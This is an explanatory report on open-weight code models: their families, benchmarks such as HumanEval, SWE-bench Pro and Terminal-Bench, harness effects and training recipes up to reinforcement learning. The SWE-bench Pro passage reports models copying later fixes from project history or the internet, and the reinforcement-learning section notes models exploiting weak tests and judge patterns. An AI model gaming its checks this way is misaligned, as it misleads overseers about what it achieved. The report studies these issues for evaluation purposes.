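# Open-weight code models: how they are trained, how far they trail closed systems, and what their spread means for cyber attack and defence

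## What open code models are and how code models are scored

An open-weight code model is a language model that writes software and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini also write software, but users can reach them only through the developer's product or interface. People disagree about how far open models trail closed ones, and about what it means for computer security that anyone can copy a capable coding model. Both arguments rely heavily on test scores, which are hard to interpret without knowing what a model consists of and what each test requires it to do.

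### Tokens, parameters and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Parameters, commonly called weights, are the numbers that determine this computation. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines AI weights as the learned parameters that, combined with a model's architecture, produce an output from an input.

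A base model has had only this next-token training. If it is given the line `def is_even(n):`, it will probably write a working function, because its training text contains a lot of similar code. If it is asked to write the function, it may instead continue with another request, because lists of requests are also common on the web. Post-training, which is everything developers do to a base model after that first stage, turns it into a model that answers questions or carries out tasks.

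Anyone may download the weights, but few people can run the largest models at home. The model hub Hugging Face lists Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* at 2.8 trillion parameters, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Developers usually quote two sizes for a large model, because most large models now use a design called mixture-of-experts. These models split parts of each layer into many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active for each token roughly determines how much computation that token takes. Alibaba puts both numbers in the name of Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, which has 480 billion parameters in total and 35 billion active.

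Neither total nor active parameter count is a reliable guide to ability. In September 2026 DeepSeek began retiring its 1.6-trillion-parameter flagship, V4-Pro, in favour of V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and about a quarter as many active ones as V4-Pro. DeepSeek said it made the change because the smaller model had done better in tests of performance, cost and speed, but it published no data to support this, according to PyTorchKR's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.4, runs one group of layers several times for each token, so it does more computation than its parameter count would suggest.

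### Open weights and open source

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the term "open-weight" for releases in which the developer makes a model's core parameters public. DeepSeek, for example, offers the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 for download under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Users get the finished parameters but not the text DeepSeek trained them on.

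A model needs more than open weights to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, as InfoQ (2024) summarised it, requires the parameters, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Initiative expects developers to share all the training data they legally can, but they may leave out raw files they have no right to pass on.

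StarCoder2, which the BigCode research collaboration released in 2024, comes close to this standard. BigCode published the weights, the training code and the dataset of source code used for training, so outsiders can inspect how the model was made. The model's licence forbids certain uses, so it is not "open source" under a strict definition.

News coverage mostly ignores the distinction, but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that "open source" for AI models primarily refers to open weights. Weights are enough to run a model or train it further. Judging a model's score is harder without the training data, because nobody outside the company can search it for the test questions.

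Licences vary among open-weight models too. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, but each has its developer's own licence instead of a standard one, and what a business may do with the model depends on that licence.

### The main families

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by researchers at Beihang University, Alibaba, ByteDance and other institutions, divides code models into general models that are good at code and specialised models that get extra training on it. Its examples of specialised models include StarCoder, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and the Qwen coding models. This distinction has since become less clear, because the newest DeepSeek and Kimi releases accept images as well as text, and their developers sell them as general models that also program.

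| Family | Developer | First release aimed at code | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | Code Llama, August 2023 | Llama 4, April 2025 |
| StarCoder | BigCode | StarCoder, May 2023 | StarCoder2, February 2024 |
| GLM | Z.ai (Zhipu) | CodeGeeX2, July 2023 | GLM-5.3, August 2026; GLM-5.4, November 2026 (weights promised at launch) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Coder, November 2023 | V4.1-Flash-1017, October 2026 |
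| Qwen | Alibaba | CodeQwen1.5, April 2024 | Qwen3-Coder, July 2025 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Kimi-Dev, June 2025 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and 20b, August 2025 | – |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | MiniMax-M2, October 2025 | M3.1-Flash-Preview, September 2026 (open weights unconfirmed) |

The last column is current to early December 2026 for DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. For the other families it gives a known release, and newer ones may exist. The DeepSeek date comes from the release list of DeepSeek (2026), and the Kimi date from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The evidence for MiniMax is thin. A headline on the page of 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that the preview went online, but this doesn't show that the weights were published.

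The GLM row shows why a release can have more than one date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks, citing the model's skill at finding security flaws. When it launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, it offered the model only to subscribers and promised the weights after "necessary safety hardening", as Willison noted in *GLM-5.4* (2026). Ordinary API access followed on 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Until Z.ai releases the weights, GLM-5.4 is in practice a closed model, although the company is known for open ones. Any estimate of how many months open models trail closed ones depends on which of these dates is counted.

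Some strong open models are not in the table. In September 2026 the phone and car maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which immediately ranked first among open-weight models on one widely used index (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*).

Open models are usually compared with the closed Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and less often with xAI's Grok. OpenAI also publishes open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. The closed models used for comparison change quickly. For example, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it compared the model's results with those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

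### Single functions: HumanEval and pass@k

OpenAI introduced HumanEval in 2021 together with Codex, an early model for writing code. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems, handwritten for the benchmark. The model being tested receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, often with an example or two, and writes the body. One problem is to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A program runs the finished function against unit tests, which compare its output with the correct answer, and the attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

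Models produce different text on different attempts, so a score has to state how many tries it allows. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it for one problem, the tester generates n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

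If a model makes n = 10 attempts at a problem and c = 3 pass, then pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the success rate. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems.

The counting formula is correct on average for any k up to n. A shortcut is to take 0.30 as the chance of success on each try and compute 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, but this gives results that are too low on average. The 0.30 is a noisy estimate, and because the shortcut's formula curves, an underestimate lowers the result more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

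The jump from 0.30 to 0.92 also shows how much the choice of k can inflate a model's score. Pass@5 describes what a user gets only if the user can tell which of the five attempts worked. A programmer without tests would have to read all five. Someone trying out an exploit on their own copy of the target program can see whether it works, so for them a high pass@k is nearly as useful as a high pass@1.

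HumanEval no longer distinguishes between strong models, since the best ones solve more than 95% of its problems. It also leaves out most of what programmers do, which is to change large programs that other people wrote.

### Repairing real projects: SWE-bench

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere released in 2023, takes its tasks from the public history of real software projects, such as the web framework Django. Each task is based on a problem (an "issue") that a user reported and a developer later fixed, adding tests for the fix. The task uses the project's code as it was just before the fix.

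The model receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood at that moment, but not the tests. It has to find the relevant files and change them. It succeeds if the tests that failed before the real fix now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The second condition catches repairs that break something else. Nobody compares the model's patch with the human one, so a very different solution can count, and so can a poor solution whose flaws the tests miss.

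Some of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague to act on or the tests checked for details that weren't in it. OpenAI had professional developers screen the tasks, and in 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that passed.

As scores on SWE-bench Verified neared the maximum, developers moved to SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, which has the same format but harder tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public set as 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

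CAIS found that a model with free use of the command line could sometimes look up the later fix for a rewound project, either in the project's stored history or by downloading the repaired version from the internet. Its testers hid the history, gave the model a fresh copy with a single starting entry, and blocked the main GitHub addresses. They warn that stronger models may find other ways to get the fix. A SWE-bench Pro score from a setup without these safeguards may therefore include some copied answers.

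### Long work in a terminal: Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, which researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute launched in 2025, tests models on some of the many technical tasks other than writing patches. It gives the model a written instruction and a command line inside a container, which is an isolated software environment. A task might be to compile an operating-system kernel from source, set up a server or train a small text classifier. The model runs commands and reads their output until it signals that the task is finished or runs out of time.

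Test scripts then check the state of the container, such as whether the server responds or the file has the right contents. They mostly don't check how the model got there. The format suits security work well because breaking into a machine or repairing one also takes a long series of commands and has a result that a script can check.

Whole-project benchmarks set even larger tasks. Commit0 (2024), for example, gives the model a software library's specification and code, with the function bodies removed, then runs the library's own tests on what the model writes.

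Terminal-Bench has had several versions with different tasks, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. By August 2026, Z.ai was reporting results on version 3.0, on which GLM-5.3 scored 28.3%. That score reflects the difficulty of the new tasks at least as much as any weakness in the model.

### The harness

A language model only produces text. To repair a project or run a server, it needs a harness, the software that connects it to a computer. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for the next step. It also controls how an overlong conversation is shortened and when to stop. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses that programmers use every day. Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line,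 exists mainly for testing.

CAIS ran the same OpenAI models on SWE-bench Pro in two agent harnesses, Terminus-2 and Codex CLI. GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the tasks in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex CLI. The smaller models gained far more from the switch. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 38.3% to 50.7%, and GPT-5.4-nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, overtaking mini. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI trains its models to work with Codex's tools and that unfamiliar tools reduce a small model's performance more, though the test did not isolate the cause.

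OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4 was higher still, at 57.7%. Chance may explain part of the remaining three-point gap, since on 731 tasks it can shift a score by up to about two points (one standard error) between runs. Different hardware, time limits or the blocked shortcuts could explain the rest.

These differences are large enough to change which model scores higher. On the developers' own numbers, GPT-5.4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%, but when both models ran in the same harness, Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 led by 56.7% to 50.5%. A shared harness removes one source of unfairness, but it may suit one model's training better than another's. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because their users can choose any harness and may not use the one behind the developer's published score.

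## Training reports: turning a general model into a code model

Many developers of open-weight models publish a technical report with the weights, so outsiders can see, at least in outline, how a general language model becomes a code model. The developer takes a base model that has finished most or all of its general pretraining, continues next-token training on a mix that is mostly code, and then fine-tunes it on programming requests with good answers. Most recent models also go through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The basic process has changed little since 2023, although the amount of extra training on code has grown roughly tenfold.

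### Collecting and cleaning the code

Nearly all training code comes from public repositories, the online folders where programmers keep a project's files and history. StarCoder2's training data includes GitHub repositories from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). It also includes bug discussions, proposed code changes (pull requests), notebooks and documentation.

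Public code is not always free to reuse. GitHub's records listed no licence for 97% of the repositories, so Lozhkov and colleagues ran a licence detector over the files. They kept files under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, and files with no licence. They dropped commercial code and "copyleft" code, whose licences require derived works to carry the same terms. Programmers could also opt out, and 91 users and organisations did, which removed 1,561 repositories. A malware scan removed 59,442 files, about 0.009% of the total.

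Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenCoder* that nearly 75% of the files they collected from GitHub were exact copies of others. To remove the duplicates, they computed a hash for each file (a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files) and kept one file per hash.

Near-copies take more work. The usual method cuts each file into overlapping runs of five words or symbols and compares the resulting sets. For two files with sets A and B, the similarity is

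J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces in both. StarCoder2's developers set the threshold for a duplicate at 0.7. Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of files would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It applies a hash function to every piece of a file and keeps the smallest value. Two files get the same smallest value with probability J, so repeating this with many hash functions gives an estimate of J from short lists of numbers. Huang and colleagues used 2,048 functions, and this step removed a further 6% of the files by volume. They also found that removing duplicates file by file gave a better model than removing duplicate repositories whole.

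Simple rules then remove files that are unlikely to teach programming. For *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) dropped a file if its lines averaged more than 100 characters, if any line exceeded 1,000 characters, or if letters made up less than a quarter of the text. Such files usually hold data or machine-generated code. Huang and colleagues wrote more than 130 rules for OpenCoder, some for a single language, such as a limit on how often a Python file uses `pass`, a statement that does nothing. They also found that keeping only repositories with many GitHub stars made the model worse, which they attributed to a loss of variety.

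To test the effect of better data, Zhu and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one from DeepSeek's old code collection and one from the new. The new collection raised the HumanEval score from 30.5% to 36.0%, and the score on MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems, from 44.6% to 49.0%. The data is the likely cause, since model size and token count were equal. They report larger gains in their introduction, 6.7 and 9.4 points, but those compare two trillion tokens of new data with one trillion of old.

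Developers also search the training data for test questions, because a model trained on the answers will get inflated scores. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, removed any text that shared a run of ten words with a test set. This method catches direct copies but could miss a solution with renamed variables.

### Mixing code with text and mathematics

A model trained only on code gets worse at other things, including understanding what a user wants. Developers therefore keep some ordinary text in the mix, and often mathematics. Hui and colleagues compared three mixes on a model with seven billion parameters:

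| Code : text : maths | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench (harder coding) | MATH (competition maths) | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 : 0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 10.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 |
| 85 : 10 : 5 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 26.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| 70 : 20 : 10 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 33.2 | 64.5 | 62.9 |

Hui and colleagues chose the last mix and wrote that it beat even the mixes with more code. It did on the overall average, but pure code scored 1.5 and 2.0 points higher in the two coding columns. The printed average for pure code is also wrong. It is given as 31.3, but the seven scores in that row average 37.3, against 55.0 for the chosen mix.

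In Hui and colleagues' tests, replacing 30% of the code with maths and text lowered coding scores by a point or two and more than doubled the maths scores. That is a good trade for a model that has to understand requests written in English. They suggest that maths and text help coding once there is enough of them, but these results don't show that. The middle mix did worse at coding than both of the others, which is hard to explain by the mix alone. With only one result per mix, the difference may be chance.

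### Continued pretraining and what it costs

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token objective as the original training. The model starts from weights that already encode a lot about language and some code, and training adjusts them on a new mix of data. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started from Llama 2, Meta's general model of that year. They got the best results by keeping Llama 2's original learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each adjustment, although developers usually lower it for fine-tuning.

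A common estimate of training cost, which Lozhkov and colleagues also use, is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

The smallest Code Llama has 7 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion further tokens, so the stage cost about

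6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations.

By the same formula, Llama 2's pretraining on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²² floating-point operations. Turning the general model into a code model therefore took a quarter as much compute as pretraining it, and anyone who can download a base model doesn't have to repeat the pretraining.

Later developers used far more compute at this stage. Zhu and colleagues took a copy of DeepSeek-V2 partway through its training, after 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 6 trillion, of which 60% was source code, 10% mathematics and 30% ordinary text. The larger version of the model has 21 billion active parameters, so this stage took roughly 7.6 × 10²³ operations. That is 36 times the Code Llama figure and more than DeepSeek-V2's training had taken up to that point.

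DeepSeek-V2 itself continued general training to 8.1 trillion tokens. The two finished models therefore share their early training, which makes comparing them unusually informative. The code model did better on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 83.9 against 79.7, and about the same on MMLU. It was worse at recalling facts, scoring 82.3 against 86.7 on TriviaQA and 47.5 against 53.4 on NaturalQuestions, even though it had trained on more tokens in total. The training mix may not be the only cause, because the two models also had different post-training. The main coding tables compare the code model with rivals but omit DeepSeek-V2, so they don't show how much the extra training improved coding.

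### Filling a gap in the middle

Ordinary next-token training teaches a model to continue from where a text stops. Programmers often work in the middle of a file, where the code below the cursor matters as much as the code above it. Fill-in-the-middle training handles this by rearranging some of the training files. Take this function:

```
def area(r):
    pi = 3.14159
    return pi * r * r
```

Suppose a random split makes the second line the gap. The training text becomes:

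```
(marker: text before the gap)   def area(r):
(marker: text after the gap)        return pi * r * r
(marker: missing text)              pi = 3.14159
```

The model still predicts one token after another, but when it gets to the missing line, the code from both sides is already in its input. An editor can later send the same arrangement with the last part empty, and the model writes the line at the cursor. In real training data, the splits can fall anywhere, even in the middle of a word.

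For fill-in-the-middle training, Rozière and colleagues rearranged 90% of eligible documents, placing the text after the gap first in half of those. They also trained otherwise identical models without the rearrangement for comparison. Across HumanEval and MBPP, rearranging lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for the 13-billion-parameter one. They accepted the lower scores because completion inside an editor was so useful. DeepSeek used fill-in-the-middle training on half the documents for its 16-billion-parameter coder, which was fast enough for an editor, and on none for its 236-billion-parameter one.

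### Training on longer inputs

The first stages use short inputs because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Llama 2 and the main stage of Code Llama used inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, or a few hundred lines of code, but a repair in a large project may require the model to read several files at once.

Developers add a shorter training stage on long inputs near the end. For Code Llama, this stage raised the input length to 16,384 tokens. Rozière and colleagues also changed how the model represents position. Code Llama is built on Llama 2, which rotates pairs of numbers inside the model by an angle that grows with the token's position. Pair i turns by θ^(−2i/d) radians per token, where d is the number of values being rotated and θ is a constant. Raising θ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 slows most of the rotations,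 which reduces the model's bias towards nearby tokens. The resulting models gave stable predictions at 100,000 tokens, well past the training length.

Extending the context window takes few tokens compared with the rest of training. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 extended its window to 128,000 tokens in two rounds of 1,000 steps, using about 75 billion training tokens, or just over 1% of the number used in its continued pretraining. Qwen2.5-Coder used around 300 billion tokens and trained on whole repositories, with each file's path placed before its contents, so the model can learn that a function called in one file is defined in another.

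Long-input training has a small price on short problems. Code Llama models lost an average of 0.5 points on HumanEval and 1.9 on MBPP.

### Synthetic instructions

Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, needs many examples of requests with good answers. Hiring professional programmers to write them is expensive, so since 2023 developers have mostly used language models instead.

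Evol-Instruct, which was adapted to programming for WizardCoder in 2023, starts from simple requests and asks a strong model to make each one harder. The prompt names a way to do it: add a constraint, replace a common requirement with a rarer one, require more steps of reasoning, include a piece of wrong code as a distraction, or demand a solution that runs faster or uses less memory. "Find the largest number in a list" might become "find the three largest numbers in a stream too long to store". The strong model then answers the new request, and the harder requests can go through another round. WizardCoder is StarCoder fine-tuned on the resulting requests and answers.

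Evol-Instruct derives all its output from the starting requests, so it inherits their narrowness. OSS-Instruct, the method behind Magicoder (also 2023), gets its variety from real code. It picks a few consecutive lines at random from an open-source file and asks a strong model to invent a programming problem inspired by them, along with a solution. For example, lines that read a timeout from a settings file might lead to a problem about parsing settings with missing values. The solution need not include the original lines. The two methods are easy to combine, and both are forms of distillation, since the student model learns from text that a stronger model wrote.

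Hui and colleagues used a method closely resembling OSS-Instruct for Qwen2.5-Coder. One model wrote requests based on GitHub snippets, a code model answered them, and a third step scored the pairs and dropped the poor ones. They fine-tuned the model first on tens of millions of varied but low-quality examples, then on millions of better ones.

A program can check many answers to coding questions, which is harder to do in most subjects. For Code Llama, Rozière and colleagues had the largest Llama 2 model write 62,000 interview-style questions, of which about 52,000 remained after they removed duplicates. The smallest Code Llama model then wrote unit tests and ten solutions for each question. The researchers ran the tests and kept the first solution to each question that passed, which left about 14,000 examples. Because the same model wrote the tests and the solutions, a wrong solution could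 pass if the tests contained the same mistake.

These synthetic examples taught format as well as skill. When Rozière and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter model on MBPP with no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 40.2% with the synthetic data in its fine-tuning and 20.4% without. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 49.4% and 46.2%. Much of the larger gap probably came from the model learning to put its answer where the test required it.

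In *C3-Bench* (2026), researchers from Alibaba and Chinese universities fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on 200,000 synthetic examples of filling a gap in code according to an instruction, such as "use a loop" or "write exactly two lines". For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of completions that followed the instruction rose from 4.3% to 48.2%, and the share that passed the tests rose from 22.9% to 39.7%. Both starting figures are for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The base model is a stronger baseline for passing tests, because 34.0% of its completions passed when it was tested in the fill-in-the-middle format it had trained on. Most of the gain was in following the instruction, which both the training examples and the benchmark target.

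### Code Llama, stage by stage

Rozière and colleagues published scores after each stage, which makes Code Llama a good worked case. They took one answer per HumanEval problem, so the percentages convert into whole problems out of 164. For the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | Tokens in the stage | HumanEval pass@1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 12.2% | 20 |
| Code training with fill-in-the-middle | 500 billion | 34.1% | 56 |
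| Long-input training | about 6 billion | 33.5% | 55 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | about 5 billion | 34.8% | 57 |

Nearly all the gain came from continued pretraining on 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code. The later changes in score amount to one or two problems and could easily be chance. Instruction fine-tuning had no consistent effect at other sizes either. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 36.0% to 42.7% but lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's from 48.8% to 41.5%.

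A separate branch specialised in Python. It started from a version without fill-in-the-middle training, which scored 32.3%, and trained on another 100 billion tokens, three quarters of them Python. The score rose to 40.2%, then fell to 38.4% after long-input training. The first stage had already covered the whole Python collection about twice, so repetition and a narrower focus still helped, at least on a Python-only test.

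To test whether starting from Llama 2 helped, Rozière and colleagues trained an identical model from random weights on the same code mix. After the full 500 billion tokens, the new model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, had only fallen to the level Code Llama reached about halfway through, 240 billion tokens earlier. Starting from Llama 2 thus saved roughly 1.0 × 10²² operations. Training Llama 2 had taken about eight times that many, so there was a saving only because the general model already existed. The comparison gives no reason to pretrain a general model first if someone wants only a code model and has no base to start from.

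Comparing the same base model's scores before and after the added training shows that the training worked, and the jump from 20 problems to 56 is too large to be luck. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from code and how much from more training of any kind. Separating the two would require a third model, Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of its usual text, and few developers pay for a run like that. The size of the gain also depends on the base model. Only about 4% of Llama 2's training tokens were code (80 billion of 2 trillion), so a newer base model already trained on much more code would probably gain less.

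### Models trained on code from the start

StarCoder2, OpenCoder and the first DeepSeek-Coder were trained from scratch rather than from a general model. In *DeepSeek-Coder*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe training their model on 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek switched to continued pretraining for the second version, less than six months after the first.

| Model | Starting point | Earlier general tokens | Code-heavy tokens | Source code in the mix |
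|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | random weights | none | 2 trillion | 87% |
| StarCoder2-15B | random weights | none | 4.1 trillion | about 85% |
| OpenCoder-8B | random weights | none | 2.5 trillion | about 92% |
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5 | about 18 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 70% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | part-trained DeepSeek-V2 | 4.2 trillion | 6 trillion | 60% |

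(The StarCoder2 and OpenCoder shares describe their collected datasets, before repetition and resampling.)

Openness was one reason to train a code model from scratch. A developer who builds on Llama 2 or Qwen2.5 starts with a model whose training data nobody outside Meta or Alibaba can inspect. StarCoder2's and OpenCoder's developers could publish their data, and OpenCoder's also released their cleaning code and intermediate checkpoints. However, the supply of clean code limits this approach. StarCoder2-15B's dataset held about 913 billion distinct tokens, so training went through it four and a half times.

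Benchmark scores don't show which route is better. Huang and colleagues list HumanEval results for the instruction-tuned versions: 83.5% for OpenCoder-8B, 72.6% for StarCoder2-15B, 88.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 34.8% for Code Llama 7B. OpenCoder and Code Llama 7B are close in size and each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens in total, yet their scores differ by almost 49 points. But most of OpenCoder's tokens were code, and it came out more than a year later, with better filtering and synthetic examples from stronger models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored five points higher than OpenCoder after training on over nine times as many tokens, though HumanEval understates differences between high-scoring models and doesn't measure Qwen's general abilities.

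Towards the end of OpenCoder's pretraining, Huang and colleagues lowered the learning rate quickly and added their best material, including algorithm exercises and synthetic code. They kept 84% of the data in this phase the same as before, because a sudden change in training data can make a model lose what it learned earlier. This kind of final phase has since become common under various names.

### Practice in 2026

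Most developers of leading open-weight models now train their general models heavily on code instead of keeping a separate line of code models. DeepSeek merged its chat and code models into DeepSeek-V2.5 in September 2024. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes a shift in research in 2025 towards reinforcement learning and software agents. General models with heavy code training suit agent work because an agent has to read instructions, plan and use tools as well as write code.

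Alibaba still makes specialised models too. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model intended for coding agents and for use on a programmer's own machine. It has 80 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active for each token. Alibaba's Qwen team used a recipe similar to Code Llama's, starting from a general base model, Qwen3-Next, continuing pretraining on a code-heavy mix (a stage it calls "mid-training"), and then fine-tuning. The code covers 370 programming languages, up from 92 for Qwen2.5-Coder, and inputs can be up to 262,144 tokens long. About 600 billion tokens of the training data come from whole repositories, which the team found more useful than single files.

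An older code model now prepares much of the data for the new one. The team had Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B rewrite web pages about programming into clean text, without advertisements or broken formatting. In a comparison of training with and without the rewriting, the score rose from 54.4 to 63.1 on EvalPlus, a stricter version of HumanEval and MBPP, and from 36.0 to 48.4 on MultiPL-E, which tests other programming languages. The score on a test of predicting what short programs do rose by less than two points. Some of these gains may come from distillation, since the older model wrote the cleaned text. When the model rewrote pages as encyclopedia-style articles, it sometimes invented references, so the team limited it to changes that preserved the content.

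The team says mid-training used "trillions of tokens", which is too vague to use in the compute formula. It gives scores for the web rewriting but no figures for the reported advantage of whole repositories. Developers choose which experiments to publish and have little reason to describe the many that failed, so a published recipe probably looks more certain than the work behind it was.

The largest change since 2023 is that continued pretraining now includes records of agents at work. Qwen's developers ran the older model on synthetic repair tasks in six harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and removed sessions that failed or contained malformed commands. Training on more sessions from one harness steadily improved results in that harness, but improved results in the others much less. OpenHands sessions helped little in SWE-agent, although SWE-agent sessions helped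 moderately in OpenHands. The same effect may explain why the GPT-5.4 models score higher in Codex CLI. An open-weight model's published score may therefore depend partly on using the harness its developer trained it on.

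## Training reports: reinforcement learning on programming tasks

Fine-tuning on recorded agent sessions teaches a model to imitate another model's work. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Programming suits reinforcement learning because many software projects already have tests that can score a model's work. A training run needs a very large number of scores, and tests produce them without a human reader. For tasks without such a check, such as writing an essay, developers often train a second model as a judge. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), a report from Z.ai and Tsinghua University on the model of that name, warns that a model in training can learn to exploit superficial patterns that such a judge rewards. A model can also exploit weak tests, and developers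 now spend a lot of effort on preventing this.

### One training step

Suppose a user reports that a calendar library rejects 29 February. The model's developer puts the library, as it stood before the fix, into a container with everything needed to run it. The harness gives the model the user's report and a command line. The model searches for the code that handles dates, edits it, perhaps writes its own test, and stops. The training program then runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if the attempt would count as a success on SWE-bench, and 0 otherwise.

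The training program repeats this several times, starting each attempt from a fresh copy of the container. The model chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. The program then compares the rewards and adjusts the weights to make the tokens in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks. Z.ai bases the adjustments only on tokens the model wrote, not on the output of its commands.

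Each attempt, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, receives a single score. A successful attempt can include several mistaken steps, and the basic method reinforces those too. The method still works because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but it needs many attempts.

### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 means little on its own, because almost every attempt at an easy task succeeds. Many developers therefore compare each attempt with the others at the same task. The best-known version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives attempt i the advantage

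A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of rewards for the group and std is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the size of A.

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more.

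If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. About 90% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures when the model solves the task a quarter of the time, but fewer than 8% do when it solves the task 1% of the time. Developers therefore look for tasks near the limit of the model's ability. For maths and science, the GLM-5 Team kept problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve.

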